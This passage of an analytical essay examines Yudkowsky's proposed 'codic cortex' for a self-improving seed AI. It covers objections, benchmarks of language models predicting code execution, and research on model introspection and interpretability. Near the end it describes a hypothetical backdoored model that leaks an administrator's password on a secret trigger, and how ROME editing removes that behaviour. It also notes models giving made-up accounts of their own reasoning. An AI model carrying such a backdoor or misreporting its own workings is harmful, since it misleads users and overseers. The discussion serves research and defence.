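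The recursive program makes 2F(*n* + 1) − 1 calls, which grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time *n* increases by 1. The iterative program makes only *n* passes. Many computer scientists would therefore describe them as two algorithms for one function, whereas Yudkowsky described them as "two identical algorithms with slightly different implementations".

His comparison with a chess pawn is more helpful. Someone who tilts a pawn sees that it is the same pawn and that it is leaning. A codic modality would likewise need to perceive both what the programs have in common and how they differ. The shared features suggest that one could replace the other, and the difference in running time gives a reason to do it.

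### Running each line on a thousand inputs

The fullest account of how a codic cortex might work came in response to a challenge from the programmer Hal Finney. On 20 May 2000, two days after Yudkowsky announced a new version of his design document, Finney wrote that he had never understood the idea. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's science fiction, unintelligent animals that improve a human coffee maker by instinct although they have never tasted coffee. Finney argued that improving a device requires knowing what it is for, and that no "unintelligent brain fragment" could know this. He asked whether the codic cortex was more than an optimizing compiler, and how it would work.

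Yudkowsky's message of 24 May gives examples of features, such as a line of code that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without first checking that the address is valid, or a guarantee elsewhere in the program that it always will be. At a much higher level, the cortex might perceive modularity, or even have intuitions about elegance, without treating either as a goal. It was also to perceive style directly. In June he wrote that the difference between typical code in the programming languages COBOL and Java should be as visible as the difference between a smooth texture and a wavy one.

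He thought exact facts about pointers were still "too crystalline" to be true perceptions. As one possible remedy, he suggested simulating each line of code on about a hundred "typical-special" inputs and a thousand random ones to form a blurred, statistical picture of what the line did.

Both kinds of input could help explain the central line of the Fibonacci loop, `a, b = b, a + b`. Random values of *a* and *b* would show that, in any program, the line sets *a* to the old *b* and *b* to the sum of the old *a* and *b*. Values from ordinary runs would show more about the line's role in this program, such as that neither number is ever negative and that *b* soon settles at about 1.618 times *a*.

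This part of the proposal was feasible at the time. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and his colleagues developed in the late 1990s, runs a program on test inputs, records the values of its variables and reports relationships that held every time. But sampling can be very slow. If one of the random inputs to the recursive Fibonacci program were 100, the run would need over 10^21 calls, which would take about 36,000 years at a billion calls per second.

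The choice of inputs also raises a problem for the separation between perception and purpose. The two Fibonacci programs return the same result for every integer from zero up and different results for every negative integer. Whether they count as the same depends on whether anyone will give them a negative number, which can't be determined from the text of either program. To choose "typical" inputs, the AI must already know something about how people or other programs will use the code.

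### What would not count as a codic cortex

Yudkowsky replied to Finney that understanding purpose was not the cortex's job. Dan Fabulich, another participant, had already made a similar defense, writing that an unintelligent part of the mind could do some of the work but would rely on the rest of the mind to give it something to do. This answer is reasonable, but it limits the modality to helping an AI see what code does. The AI's general intelligence would still have to work out what the code is for.

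The same requirement excluded existing programs such as compilers and decompilers (which turn machine code back into something closer to source code), because they are not part of a larger mind that forms concepts from what they extract. Both analyze programs and would share some features with a codic cortex. Yudkowsky compared this to the overlap between the visual cortex and design software.

He also argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no sensory modality for chess. Deep Blue evaluated individual positions but, as he understood it, did not look for patterns that recurred across the positions in its search. It could also play chess without any larger system, whereas a sensory modality is helpless on its own. He conceded that this dependence was not part of the definition of a modality, but thought it held in practice. Kasparov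 had no chess cortex either and relied on an ordinary visual cortex and powerful concepts about what he saw.

A spreadsheet failed for a simpler reason. It represents budgets well, but it supports neither concept formation nor introspection.

These exclusions make the proposal hard to test, because no program can qualify until it is part of a mind. Yudkowsky still thought that programmers could usefully work on a modality by itself, since modalities evolved early and depend less on the rest of the mind. But the programmers would need to know where the modality's work stopped, and this was unclear. For example, assigning teachers to classrooms can be mathematically the same problem as coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. Schoon (2001), in *Codic Cortex*, asked whether the codic cortex or some other module would notice this.

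It would probably be another part of the mind under the 2002 paper's division of labor. The paper assigns seeing one pawn in two positions to the modality and recognizing two butterflies as members of a category to concepts. The Fibonacci test lies somewhere between the pawn and the classrooms, and the paper allows that the levels overlap.

### Rice's theorem and approximate perception

A theorem published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 also limits any codic modality. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "returns 0 for some input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

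Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text, gives a short proof. Suppose that a program D could always decide the property. Let A be a program that has the property and B a program that lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program E that runs D on E's own text, then behaves like B if D outputs yes and like A if D outputs no. E therefore lacks the property if D outputs yes and has it if D outputs no. D is wrong about E in both cases, so no such D can exist.

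"Computes the same function as `fib_iterative`" is a property of this kind, so no modality could recognize every program equivalent to the Fibonacci loop without ever making a mistake. Testing doesn't remove this limit, since a program could match the loop on 1,100 inputs and differ on the next. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but having finite memory helps little in practice, because a machine with just 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

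Rice's theorem rules out a perceiver that is right about every program, but Yudkowsky did not propose one. Human vision is also subject to illusions, and most possible arrangements of pixels look like static to us. It works because the scenes people encounter are highly structured. Yudkowsky expected a codic modality to depend on structure in the same way, and wrote that one able to analyze all possible code equally well would probably be a design error. Programs that people write to be understood are a tiny and unusually orderly fraction of all programs. For example, a few lines of algebra are enough to prove that the Fibonacci pair agree on every whole number from zero up.

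A more serious problem is the harm a mistake could do. Suppose someone changes `range(n)` to `range(n + 1)` in the loop. The starting values and the addition rule stay the same, and every result is still a Fibonacci number, but the program now returns the next number in the sequence. An AI that used its modality to recognize the familiar pattern could easily miss this. If it installed a faulty rewrite, it might damage the faculty it would need to notice the fault, and so be unable to correct itself the way a person who misjudges a shape can by looking again.

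A partial answer comes from Yudkowsky's discussion of billiard balls with Goertzel, where he wrote that the process that first notices a pattern can be simpler and sloppier than the one that verifies it. For code, the modality could flag two programs as possibly equivalent, and slower reasoning or a proof could check whether they are. The AI would then find promising changes faster but would still have to confirm them carefully. If its rewrites gradually moved away from human programming style, it would also have to adapt the modality to the new style.

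Yudkowsky never built a codic modality or fully specified one. Marr had named features and given procedures for computing them, so other researchers could program those procedures and compare them with the brain. For the codic modality, Yudkowsky offered a few example features, a suggestion about sampling and the Fibonacci question, which he posed in the 2002 paper without listing the features that would answer it. He described his account of the mind as descriptive rather than constructive, and intended to start building once the Singularity Institute had the funding. An old version of the seed AI entry on the AI Alignment Forum names the institute among the organizations pursuing seed AI but lists no known seed AI.

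## Would an AI be a natural programmer?

A seed AI would have to be far better at programming than at most other things to take over much of its programmers' work while it was still less intelligent than they were. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with "relatively primitive general intelligence" might already program better than people do if it had a codic modality.

### The blind painter

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that people are poorly equipped to program, since our ancestors had no programs to write. In 1998 he compared programming to learning geometry, or rotating a solid object in one's head, without a visual cortex. In 2002 he compared human programmers to a blind painter who has to place one pixel at a time.

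In June 2000, Yudkowsky responded to the objection that code is inherently abstract and no sense could help with it. He compared programmers to people who regain their sight after long blindness. These people have to reason consciously about what they see, even to tell a smooth texture from a wavy one, yet nobody concludes that vision is an abstract task. Programmers might likewise find code abstract only because they lack a sense for it.

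The comparison probably overstates the handicap. Kasparov had no chess cortex either, but he became world champion through practice. An experienced programmer recognizes a common kind of loop without working through it, much as a strong chess player recognizes a familiar position. Yudkowsky also blamed the fragility of human programs on our blindness to code, but elsewhere in the same paper he attributes it to how programs originate and run. Genomes and neural circuits come from a long line of ancestors that survived small errors, while a finished program has no such history and runs on chips that do exactly what the code specifies. Even a programmer who perceived code perfectly would have to write for those chips, so that source of fragility would remain.

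The rest of the case is that an AI would be faster and more patient than a human programmer. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps. A processor in 2002 could perform two billion in the same time. A computer runs the recursive Fibonacci program for *n* = 30 in under a second. A person tracing it by hand, at one call per second, would need 31 days without sleep and would surely make mistakes.

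A skilled person may still beat an optimizing compiler on a short, time-critical piece of machine code, but few people bother to try, because the work is dull and the compiler does it for the whole program. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would apply the same tireless effort to higher levels of design. In his 1998 essay, he imagined Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI programmer would similarly combine insight with mechanical search.

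In 2002 he added that these advantages of ordinary programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", since fast parts do not guarantee fast thoughts.

### Hall's objection

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist known for his work on nanotechnology, found the blind-painter argument appealing but wrong. His reply, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, starts with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines of code a day until learning about loops.

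The programmer had been typing out by hand what a loop could have repeated. Hall thought any intelligent mind could get bored, because boredom prompts us to automate dull work. His point is a fair warning against treating patience as skill. But an AI could notice and automate repetitive tasks without getting careless when no shortcut exists. Yudkowsky had joked that if people could edit their own source code, they would put a volume control on boredom and turn it down at tax time, which would still leave boredom available when it is useful.

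Hall's main argument is that the hard part of programming is inventing concepts and representations, and understanding whatever the program deals with. To write a good weather simulation, for example, one has to know about weather. Much of the low-level work is bookkeeping, which computers do far faster than people, but Hall saw no reason for that advantage to extend to the hard part. He considered programming "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to do it.

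The history of automatic programming supported him. Until the early 1980s, researchers tried to build systems that would write programs from the same specifications a human developer receives. The field had disappeared by the end of the decade. One of Hall's mentors, who wrote his doctoral thesis on its last project, believed it failed because no one could make a machine understand the specifications without first solving general AI.

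If programming requires general intelligence, a special organ for code is unlikely to make an AI much better at programming than at everything else. Hall also pointed out that the average person can hardly program and knows nothing about how an AI works. A merely human-level AI would know nothing about it either. To improve itself significantly, it would have to outdo a whole sector of the world's smartest people, each of whom had spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques involved.

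Human programming was also improving. Hall had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and could now do in a few lines what had taken a whole box of cards in the 1970s. People had achieved this with the same brains, by inventing better languages and new ideas. He had seen no argument that rewriting the brain would work better. This progress is a good reason not to treat human programming ability as fixed, but it gives people no lasting lead, since an AI could use the same languages and ideas.

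The comparison with the average person has proved flawed because it conflates intelligence with knowledge. Developers now train AI systems on much of the published AI research, so a system can know far more about the subject than most people even if it reasons no better.

The claim that programming is AI-complete has proved more accurate. Machines learned to write programs and to follow instructions in ordinary English at about the same time, and largely from the same training. But Hall also expected that by the time an AI could program, its developers would have worked out how programming works. Instead, developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text and code, and the networks learned to program without anyone having worked that out.

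### Christiano's objection and the replies to it

These networks are language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. They read a program as a string of short chunks of characters, just as they read an English sentence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, used them as evidence against the codic cortex in a June 2022 discussion on LessWrong. He said the AI systems then writing code were learning to do it with styles and tools similar to humans', and without any new perceptual modality. He also saw no sign that AI was pulling ahead in software, and thought it would probably reach human level there at roughly the same time as in other fields.

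Yudkowsky's 2002 claim was about what an AI could do if its programmers gave it a sensory modality for code, which he called a codic modality. Nobody had given language models one, so Christiano's evidence doesn't refute the claim. But that also leaves the claim with no evidence in its favor, and it matters less because developers found a way to build capable AI programmers without a codic modality.

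Language models may have developed a modality for code by themselves. They write like humans because they learned from human code and because people have to read the results, so their style reveals little about how they process code internally. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop edge detectors that no programmer wrote, and a network trained on code could have developed detectors for loops, unused results or missing checks. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that a good programmer would have a codic cortex but wrong that people would build it.

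### What language models perceive in a program

A language model processes its input through many layers, each working on the output of the one before, so its structure roughly suits a modality like Marr's. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) describes a search for "concept layers" that represent what code means regardless of the programming language. A model with such layers could represent a Python loop and its Java equivalent in much the same way, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted for the two Fibonacci programs.

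The search is difficult because models pack several unrelated features into the same artificial neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to separate the mixed signals into individual features. It uses these features to help find how a model represents whether a program is valid. But researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether an explanation of a code model is correct. Even a clear "loop detector" would not amount to a codic cortex unless the model relied on it when writing code.

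Tests of behavior give clearer results. A codic modality was supposed to let an AI see past a program's names and layout to what it does. Ideally, according to the LessWrong post *Sensory modality for code*, the AI could then recreate the program from a description of its function alone.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a public collection of short Python functions, each with an input for which the model has to predict the exact output. They changed the form of the functions by swapping operands, moving blocks of code, converting one kind of loop into another and inserting code that does nothing. In a separate version, they replaced the names in each function with names from 50 popular Python projects, which looked ordinary but no longer hinted at what the function was for. They ran the altered programs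 to check that the outputs had stayed the same.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 99% correct on the original functions to about 76% on both altered versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99%, but fell only to 96% when the structure changed and 98% when the names did. Changing the form of a short program can therefore have little effect on a language model's accuracy.

Spiess and colleagues also tested the models on unchanged code with new inputs, ten for each of 684 functions. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 80%, and it got all ten inputs right for only 56% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed at 99%, and it got all ten right for 97% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on inputs that made a function crash, identifying the right error only 49% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2. The prompt asked for an output value, so the models may have made one up.

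GPT-5.2's scores probably understate what it could do. The researchers ran the commercial models on default settings, which can determine how much a model reasons before it answers. The smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 97% on both the original and the new inputs, which would be surprising if ability alone explained the difference. CRUXEval had been public for about two years, so GPT-5.2 may have learned some of the original answers in training.

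### Looking at code and working through it

Yudkowsky meant the codic cortex to take in a whole program at once, so a model that relied on one should do fairly well without writing out intermediate steps.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, compared models with and without this kind of reasoning. They assembled 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems, and did not let the models run any code. Each case had four questions. Two were about the program's final output, one for an input that led to a short run and one for an input that led to a longer run. The other two were about the values of certain variables in the longer run, first partway through a loop and then just after it ended. In one case, the loop ran five times on the short input and 1,002 times on the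 long one, and the model had to give three values after 501 passes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model. These are its scores with reasoning set to high and to the minimum:

| Question | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

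GPT-5.6 Sol does better when it works through the steps, as a human would. DeepSeek's V4 Pro depended on reasoning even more, answering 53% of the questions about the middle of a loop with high reasoning and almost none without it.

This does not rule out some perception of code. GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly half the short runs right with hardly any reasoning. Few people could do that with contest programs, although Chen and colleagues did not test any people. An AI could also perceive code well and still fail to predict a long run, just as someone with perfect eyesight can see every ball on a billiard table without knowing where the balls will be after a thousand collisions. A codic modality might show an AI that a loop keeps a running total without giving it the total after 501 passes. The results are evidence against an ability to see execution at a glance, but they reveal less about the perception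 of structure.

The results do support Yudkowsky's caveat about speed. An ordinary computer runs a loop of 1,002 passes in about a millisecond without mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol runs on very fast hardware and reasons at length, but still gets almost a quarter of the longer runs wrong. For one routine, which finds the cheapest way to move goods through a network, the best of the seven model settings answered 6 of 120 questions correctly. The model could recover the lost speed by running the program, but a person could also do that.

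### Skill without a special sense

Even so, AI became very good at writing code. In the same 2022 discussion, Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, doubted that language models could reach fully automatic programming. He said he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, an AI assistant that suggested code as people typed, improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter. Three years later, experienced programmers were giving up writing code by hand. Adam Tornhill, whose account appears in *November Inflection* on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, wrote his last lines by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. He has since released plenty of code that AI agents wrote under his direction. Another programmer, Simon Willison, describes small improvements in the models that suddenly put much harder coding problems within reach.

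These are personal accounts, and both men were still directing the work. But turning a developer's instructions into working software is what the automatic programming researchers had failed to get machines to do.

Like Yudkowsky's merger of Kasparov and Deep Blue, the agents can also draw on the computer's speed. An agent can write a change, run hundreds of tests, read the errors and try again without getting bored. It uses the same kinds of tools that people use, but works faster and for longer at a stretch. The advantage Yudkowsky expected from serial speed and patience is therefore real, although it does not require a new sense.

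AI is much better at programming than at most physical work. Whether AI is better at programming than at other mental work is less clear, since the same models also write essays, translate and do advanced mathematics. Programming is well suited to training because there is a vast amount of public code to learn from, and because a computer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests, so a model can get as much practice as its developers can pay for. Formal mathematics shares the second advantage, because a computer can check each step of a proof. These advantages explain much of AI's strength in programming without a codic cortex.

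An experiment at Meta came closer to adding the missing sense. Its researchers trained a small version of their Code World Model on records of Python programs running, to teach it how each step changes the program's variables. Chen and colleagues report that this raised its score on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. If the blind-painter argument is right, better perception of code should improve programming, but in this case it did not. A larger model might benefit more, and seeing execution is only part of what Yudkowsky had in mind.

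Yudkowsky may still be right that AI will surpass people at programming before it matches them at everything else. But he expected that a fairly primitive mind with a special talent for code could do this, and the systems that now program well have broad knowledge and can discuss almost any subject. If programming ability generally develops alongside other abilities, a young seed AI could not take over the work of improving itself early on. Its programmers would have to do that work until it was capable in most other respects as well.

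## Access to one's own design: digital minds and brains compared

Yudkowsky's first premise was that a seed AI would have open access to its own design. This would give it an advantage over its programmers even if it had no special talent for code. The premise suits a program that people wrote line by line much better than it suits the neural networks they built later.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

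In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky observed that computers are well suited to execution traces and lossless serialization. An execution trace records each step a program took. Serialization saves a running program's whole state to a file, so that the program can later resume from exactly that point. With both, an AI that reached a wrong conclusion could return to the moment before the mistake, rerun the thought and find the faulty step, whereas a person who has just misremembered a name can only try again to recall it.

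An AI could also move to a bigger computer. Yudkowsky used an estimate that human evolution took about five million years to increase prefrontal cortex capacity sixfold, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence is more software than hardware.

Later writers put more weight on experiments. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), pointed out that an employer can train employees but cannot perform precise, repeatable brain surgery on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave the example of a brain emulation, a software simulation of a particular brain. Its operators could add neurons to one area, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happened.

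*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) described how a digital mind could experiment on itself by making thousands or even millions of copies, changing each one differently, testing them all at length and deleting those that were no better. The original would stay unchanged, so a failed experiment would waste only computer time. The gains could be large, since better algorithms have sometimes improved performance more than faster hardware has. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

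But Sotala warned that most of a digital mind's advantages depend on its being easy to understand and modify. Programmers could design an AI to be both, and it could even read its own design documents. A mind upload, a human mind moved onto a computer, might understand its own workings no better than the original person did. It could alter any of its simulated neurons but might not know which ones to alter.

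### What people know about their own minds

People overestimate how well they can observe their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

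Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why anyone would make them, so an onlooker would give much the same explanation. In their stocking study, shoppers knew which pair they preferred but could not observe how they had come to prefer it. This supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of human introspection. It is also a reason for caution about an AI's account of itself, because a system can describe its own workings fluently without having examined them.

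In an email exchange with Yudkowsky in February 2002, Ben Goertzel used the brain to illustrate three depths of self-modification. The human brain can acquire knowledge, and even new ways of learning, but its low-level mechanisms stay fixed. A more flexible brain could give itself new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. An even more flexible brain could replace its neurons with entirely different structures. Yudkowsky equated the step from the second brain to the third with the step from deliberately changing mental content to deliberately changing source code.

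### From access to safe editing

An upload has access to its design because it can read and change any part of the file. The design is legible only if someone looking at a part can tell what it does. Understanding the part also requires knowing why it is there and what depends on it. Editing it safely further requires a way to make the change without breaking something.

Having one of these does not guarantee the next. Anyone can now get access to their own genome by buying a readout of its roughly three billion letters, but almost none of it will be legible to them.

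Code can be easy to read and still hard to understand. The video game *Quake III Arena* (1999) contains a famous shortcut for computing one divided by a square root, a calculation used constantly in the game's graphics. The central line treats a number's bits as if they were a whole number, halves it, and subtracts the result from the constant 0x5f3759df. The comment on that line in the source code is a swear word with a question mark. Any programmer can follow the operations, but few could explain why they give a good approximation.

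Understanding a fault does not make it safe to repair. In the 1990s, programmers knew why many computers would mishandle the year 2000. The software stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Adding two digits was a simple edit, but many other programs and files relied on the old format, and organizations spent years finding them.

Yudkowsky could largely take legibility for granted, because programmers would write his AI.

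### A short program and billions of weights

In a neural network, the source code and the learned abilities are in different places. This Python function is a simple artificial neuron:

```python
def fires(x1, x2, w1, w2, t):
    return w1 * x1 + w2 * x2 > t
```

The inputs `x1` and `x2` are each 0 or 1, and the neuron fires if their weighted sum exceeds the threshold `t`. Suppose both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 0.5, either input is enough, so it computes OR. When Eurisko replaced an AND with an OR, Lenat could see the change in the text of the rule. In the neuron, the same change lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 and leaves the function's code untouched.

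A language model repeats this kind of arithmetic on an enormous scale. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. A good programmer can write the code that runs it in under a thousand lines, mostly for multiplying and adding. Reading that code would show how the network calculates its output, but not whether it can produce French text. Reading the weights at one per second would take about 250 years and would not show this either, because no single weight stands for French.

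Yudkowsky's distinction between mental content and source code does not fit an AI built on a neural network well. The network's weights are content in that the program loads them as data, but they also hold the procedures the network has learned, including whatever it does when it reasons or writes software. Such an AI could understand all of its source code and still know very little about how it thinks. Source code still matters because developers also write the program that trains the network, and a better training program can produce a better network. But it is possible to know how to train a network without understanding how the trained network thinks, just as a teacher can teach without knowing any neuroscience.

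The three kinds of mind compare as follows:

| | Human brain | Hand-written AI | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording every low-level step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Telling what a part is for | Roughly, for whole regions | Usually, if the programmers wrote it clearly | Sometimes, with special tools |
| Changing one element exactly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the whole and restoring an old version | No | Yes | Yes |
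| Using more hardware | No | Yes | Yes, but a larger network needs new training |

A neural network therefore has nearly all the access to its own design that Yudkowsky wanted, but little of the legibility. In this respect it is more like one of Sotala's uploads than like an AI designed to be easy to understand. Nate Soares draws the same contrast between clean and opaque minds.

A network also cannot automatically use this access. A model that someone talks to through a website cannot open the file that holds its weights unless its developers let it. They have good reason to be careful, as Lenat did when he put part of Eurisko's code off limits.

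### What models can report about themselves

A network might still be able to observe its own processing from within and describe what it finds, but its descriptions are hard to trust. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave ordinary reasons for liking stockings.

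Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for introspection in 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the researchers could measure its preference directly:

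preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. Both methods usually gave the right answer, but often on different items. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model with access to its own knowledge should predict its own preferences better than another model's. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing every model's answers with every model's probabilities on the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed enough for the comparison to be informative. The answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a model that differed only in the random numbers its training started from. A second experiment, on predicting the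 next word, also found no sign that models had special access to their own knowledge. The models seem to have answered questions about grammar from what they had learned about grammar, not from access to the preferences they were asked to report.

Song and colleagues had to look for naturally occurring self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted something for the model to find. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". Subtracting the average for other words left a pattern that represented dust:

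pattern(dust) = activations(dust) − average activations(other words).

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added a multiple of this pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and also identify the thought. The order mattered because it excluded cases where the model inferred the injection from its own talk about dust.

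Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it more agreeable. In one failure, it denied detecting a thought about the ocean and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

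In another experiment, Lindsey made the model appear to have answered "bread", a word unrelated to the conversation, then asked if it had meant to say that. It normally called the answer an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own. It evidently used some record of what it had been about to say, but it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

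Detecting something and identifying it may be separate abilities. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected patterns of random numbers in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it claimed to notice had no discernible logic. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar prompt, a second model grades detection and identification separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that models' self-descriptions can change or even contradict each other when researchers rephrase the question. Models also tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the question suggests.

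Lindsey's results are good evidence that some models have a limited kind of introspection, but a seed AI would need far more. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to observe how it directs its attention, forms memories and strengthens its skills, because it might improve those processes. Lindsey tested whether a model could notice one strong, foreign idea, and it usually could not.

### Training models to explain themselves

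Most models have never been trained to describe their own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one to do this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They started with features that a sparse autoencoder had already extracted from Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with a description of what it responds to, such as city names. They trained a copy of Llama to produce the description when given the feature, and trained other models on the same task. They then tested all the models on 1,550 features that were not in the training data.

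Another language model graded each description against the existing one. For whole activations, which are more complicated than single features and which no one had labeled, the researchers measured how well a description predicted where in a text the activation would be strong. Both scores are out of 100:

| Source of the description | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
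| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score on new features, so it had failed earlier partly because it lacked practice. A model nine times its size described the smaller model less accurately than the smaller model described itself, especially on whole activations. Li and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in two other tasks. In one, the model predicted how its output would change if someone replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different sentence. In the other, it predicted the effect of deleting part of the input, such as a hint.

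They call this privileged access, but the closely related model did just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from shared representations, which agrees with what Song and colleagues found about similar models. The larger model needed a translation from the smaller model's activations to its own before it could read a feature. It scored only 63.9 on new features when it had to learn that translation from scratch along with the task.

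Privileged access of this sort would still be useful to a seed AI, because it could always study a close relative, its own latest copy. A harder problem is that the descriptions go out of date. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained only the copy, so the copy learned to describe what it had been before the training. A seed AI that rewrote itself would have the same problem after every major change. Barez and colleagues discuss newer work in which researchers trained models to report what a round of training changed in their weights, which is closer to what a self-modifying system would need.

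The training also relies on existing interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what happens inside a network. Li and colleagues used the tools' output as the correct answers, so the model learned to reproduce what the tools could already find, more efficiently and for new cases. If a tool misses a process entirely, this kind of training will not teach the model to mention it.

### Reading the weights with tools

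An AI with access to its weights could also apply these tools to itself without any introspection, as a surgeon might study a scan of their own brain. What it could learn would then be limited by how good the tools are.

According to Barez and colleagues, current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a network's activations accurately without computing them the way the network does. A feature may have a clear meaning but play no part in the behavior someone wants to explain. A circuit, a set of connected parts that together perform a task, may account for every test case even though the network has a second, unnoticed way of performing it.

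Even small networks have proved hard to explain. Researchers trained some on group operations, a family of simple mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2023 one team published an explanation of how the networks did this. The next year a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. These careful studies examined networks that perform a single task, while a large language model performs a great many.

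The tools also require a lot of computation. Training cross-layer transcoders, which trace how features in one layer affect later ones, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion weights. Barez and colleagues consider this infeasible for the largest models for now.

AI agents can already run tools that read a model's internal state without human help, which would suit a seed AI. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents investigating a model gained no clear benefit from these tools. Agents can instead learn about a model without access to its weights, by giving it inputs and observing what it does.

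Using the tools for self-improvement adds a further risk. Barez and colleagues warn that if an AI uses its analysis to improve a model that then carries out the next analysis, errors in the first round may grow in the second. The system could score steadily better on measures of interpretability while its understanding stayed the same. Yudkowsky's loop therefore needs some outside check that the system really understands what it is analyzing.

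### Editing the weights

Researchers have made more progress with small, precise edits. One well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first finds where a network stores a fact. Barez and colleagues imagine a web service whose model reveals an administrator's password whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. ROME would scramble the input so that the model no longer gave the password, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. It would then edit the layer that did most to bring the password back.

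A layer contains a table of weights, W, that turns an input list of numbers *x* into an output W*x*. ROME adds a correction built from two further lists, *u* and *v*:

(W + *uv*ᵀ)*x* = W*x* + (*v* · *x*)*u*.

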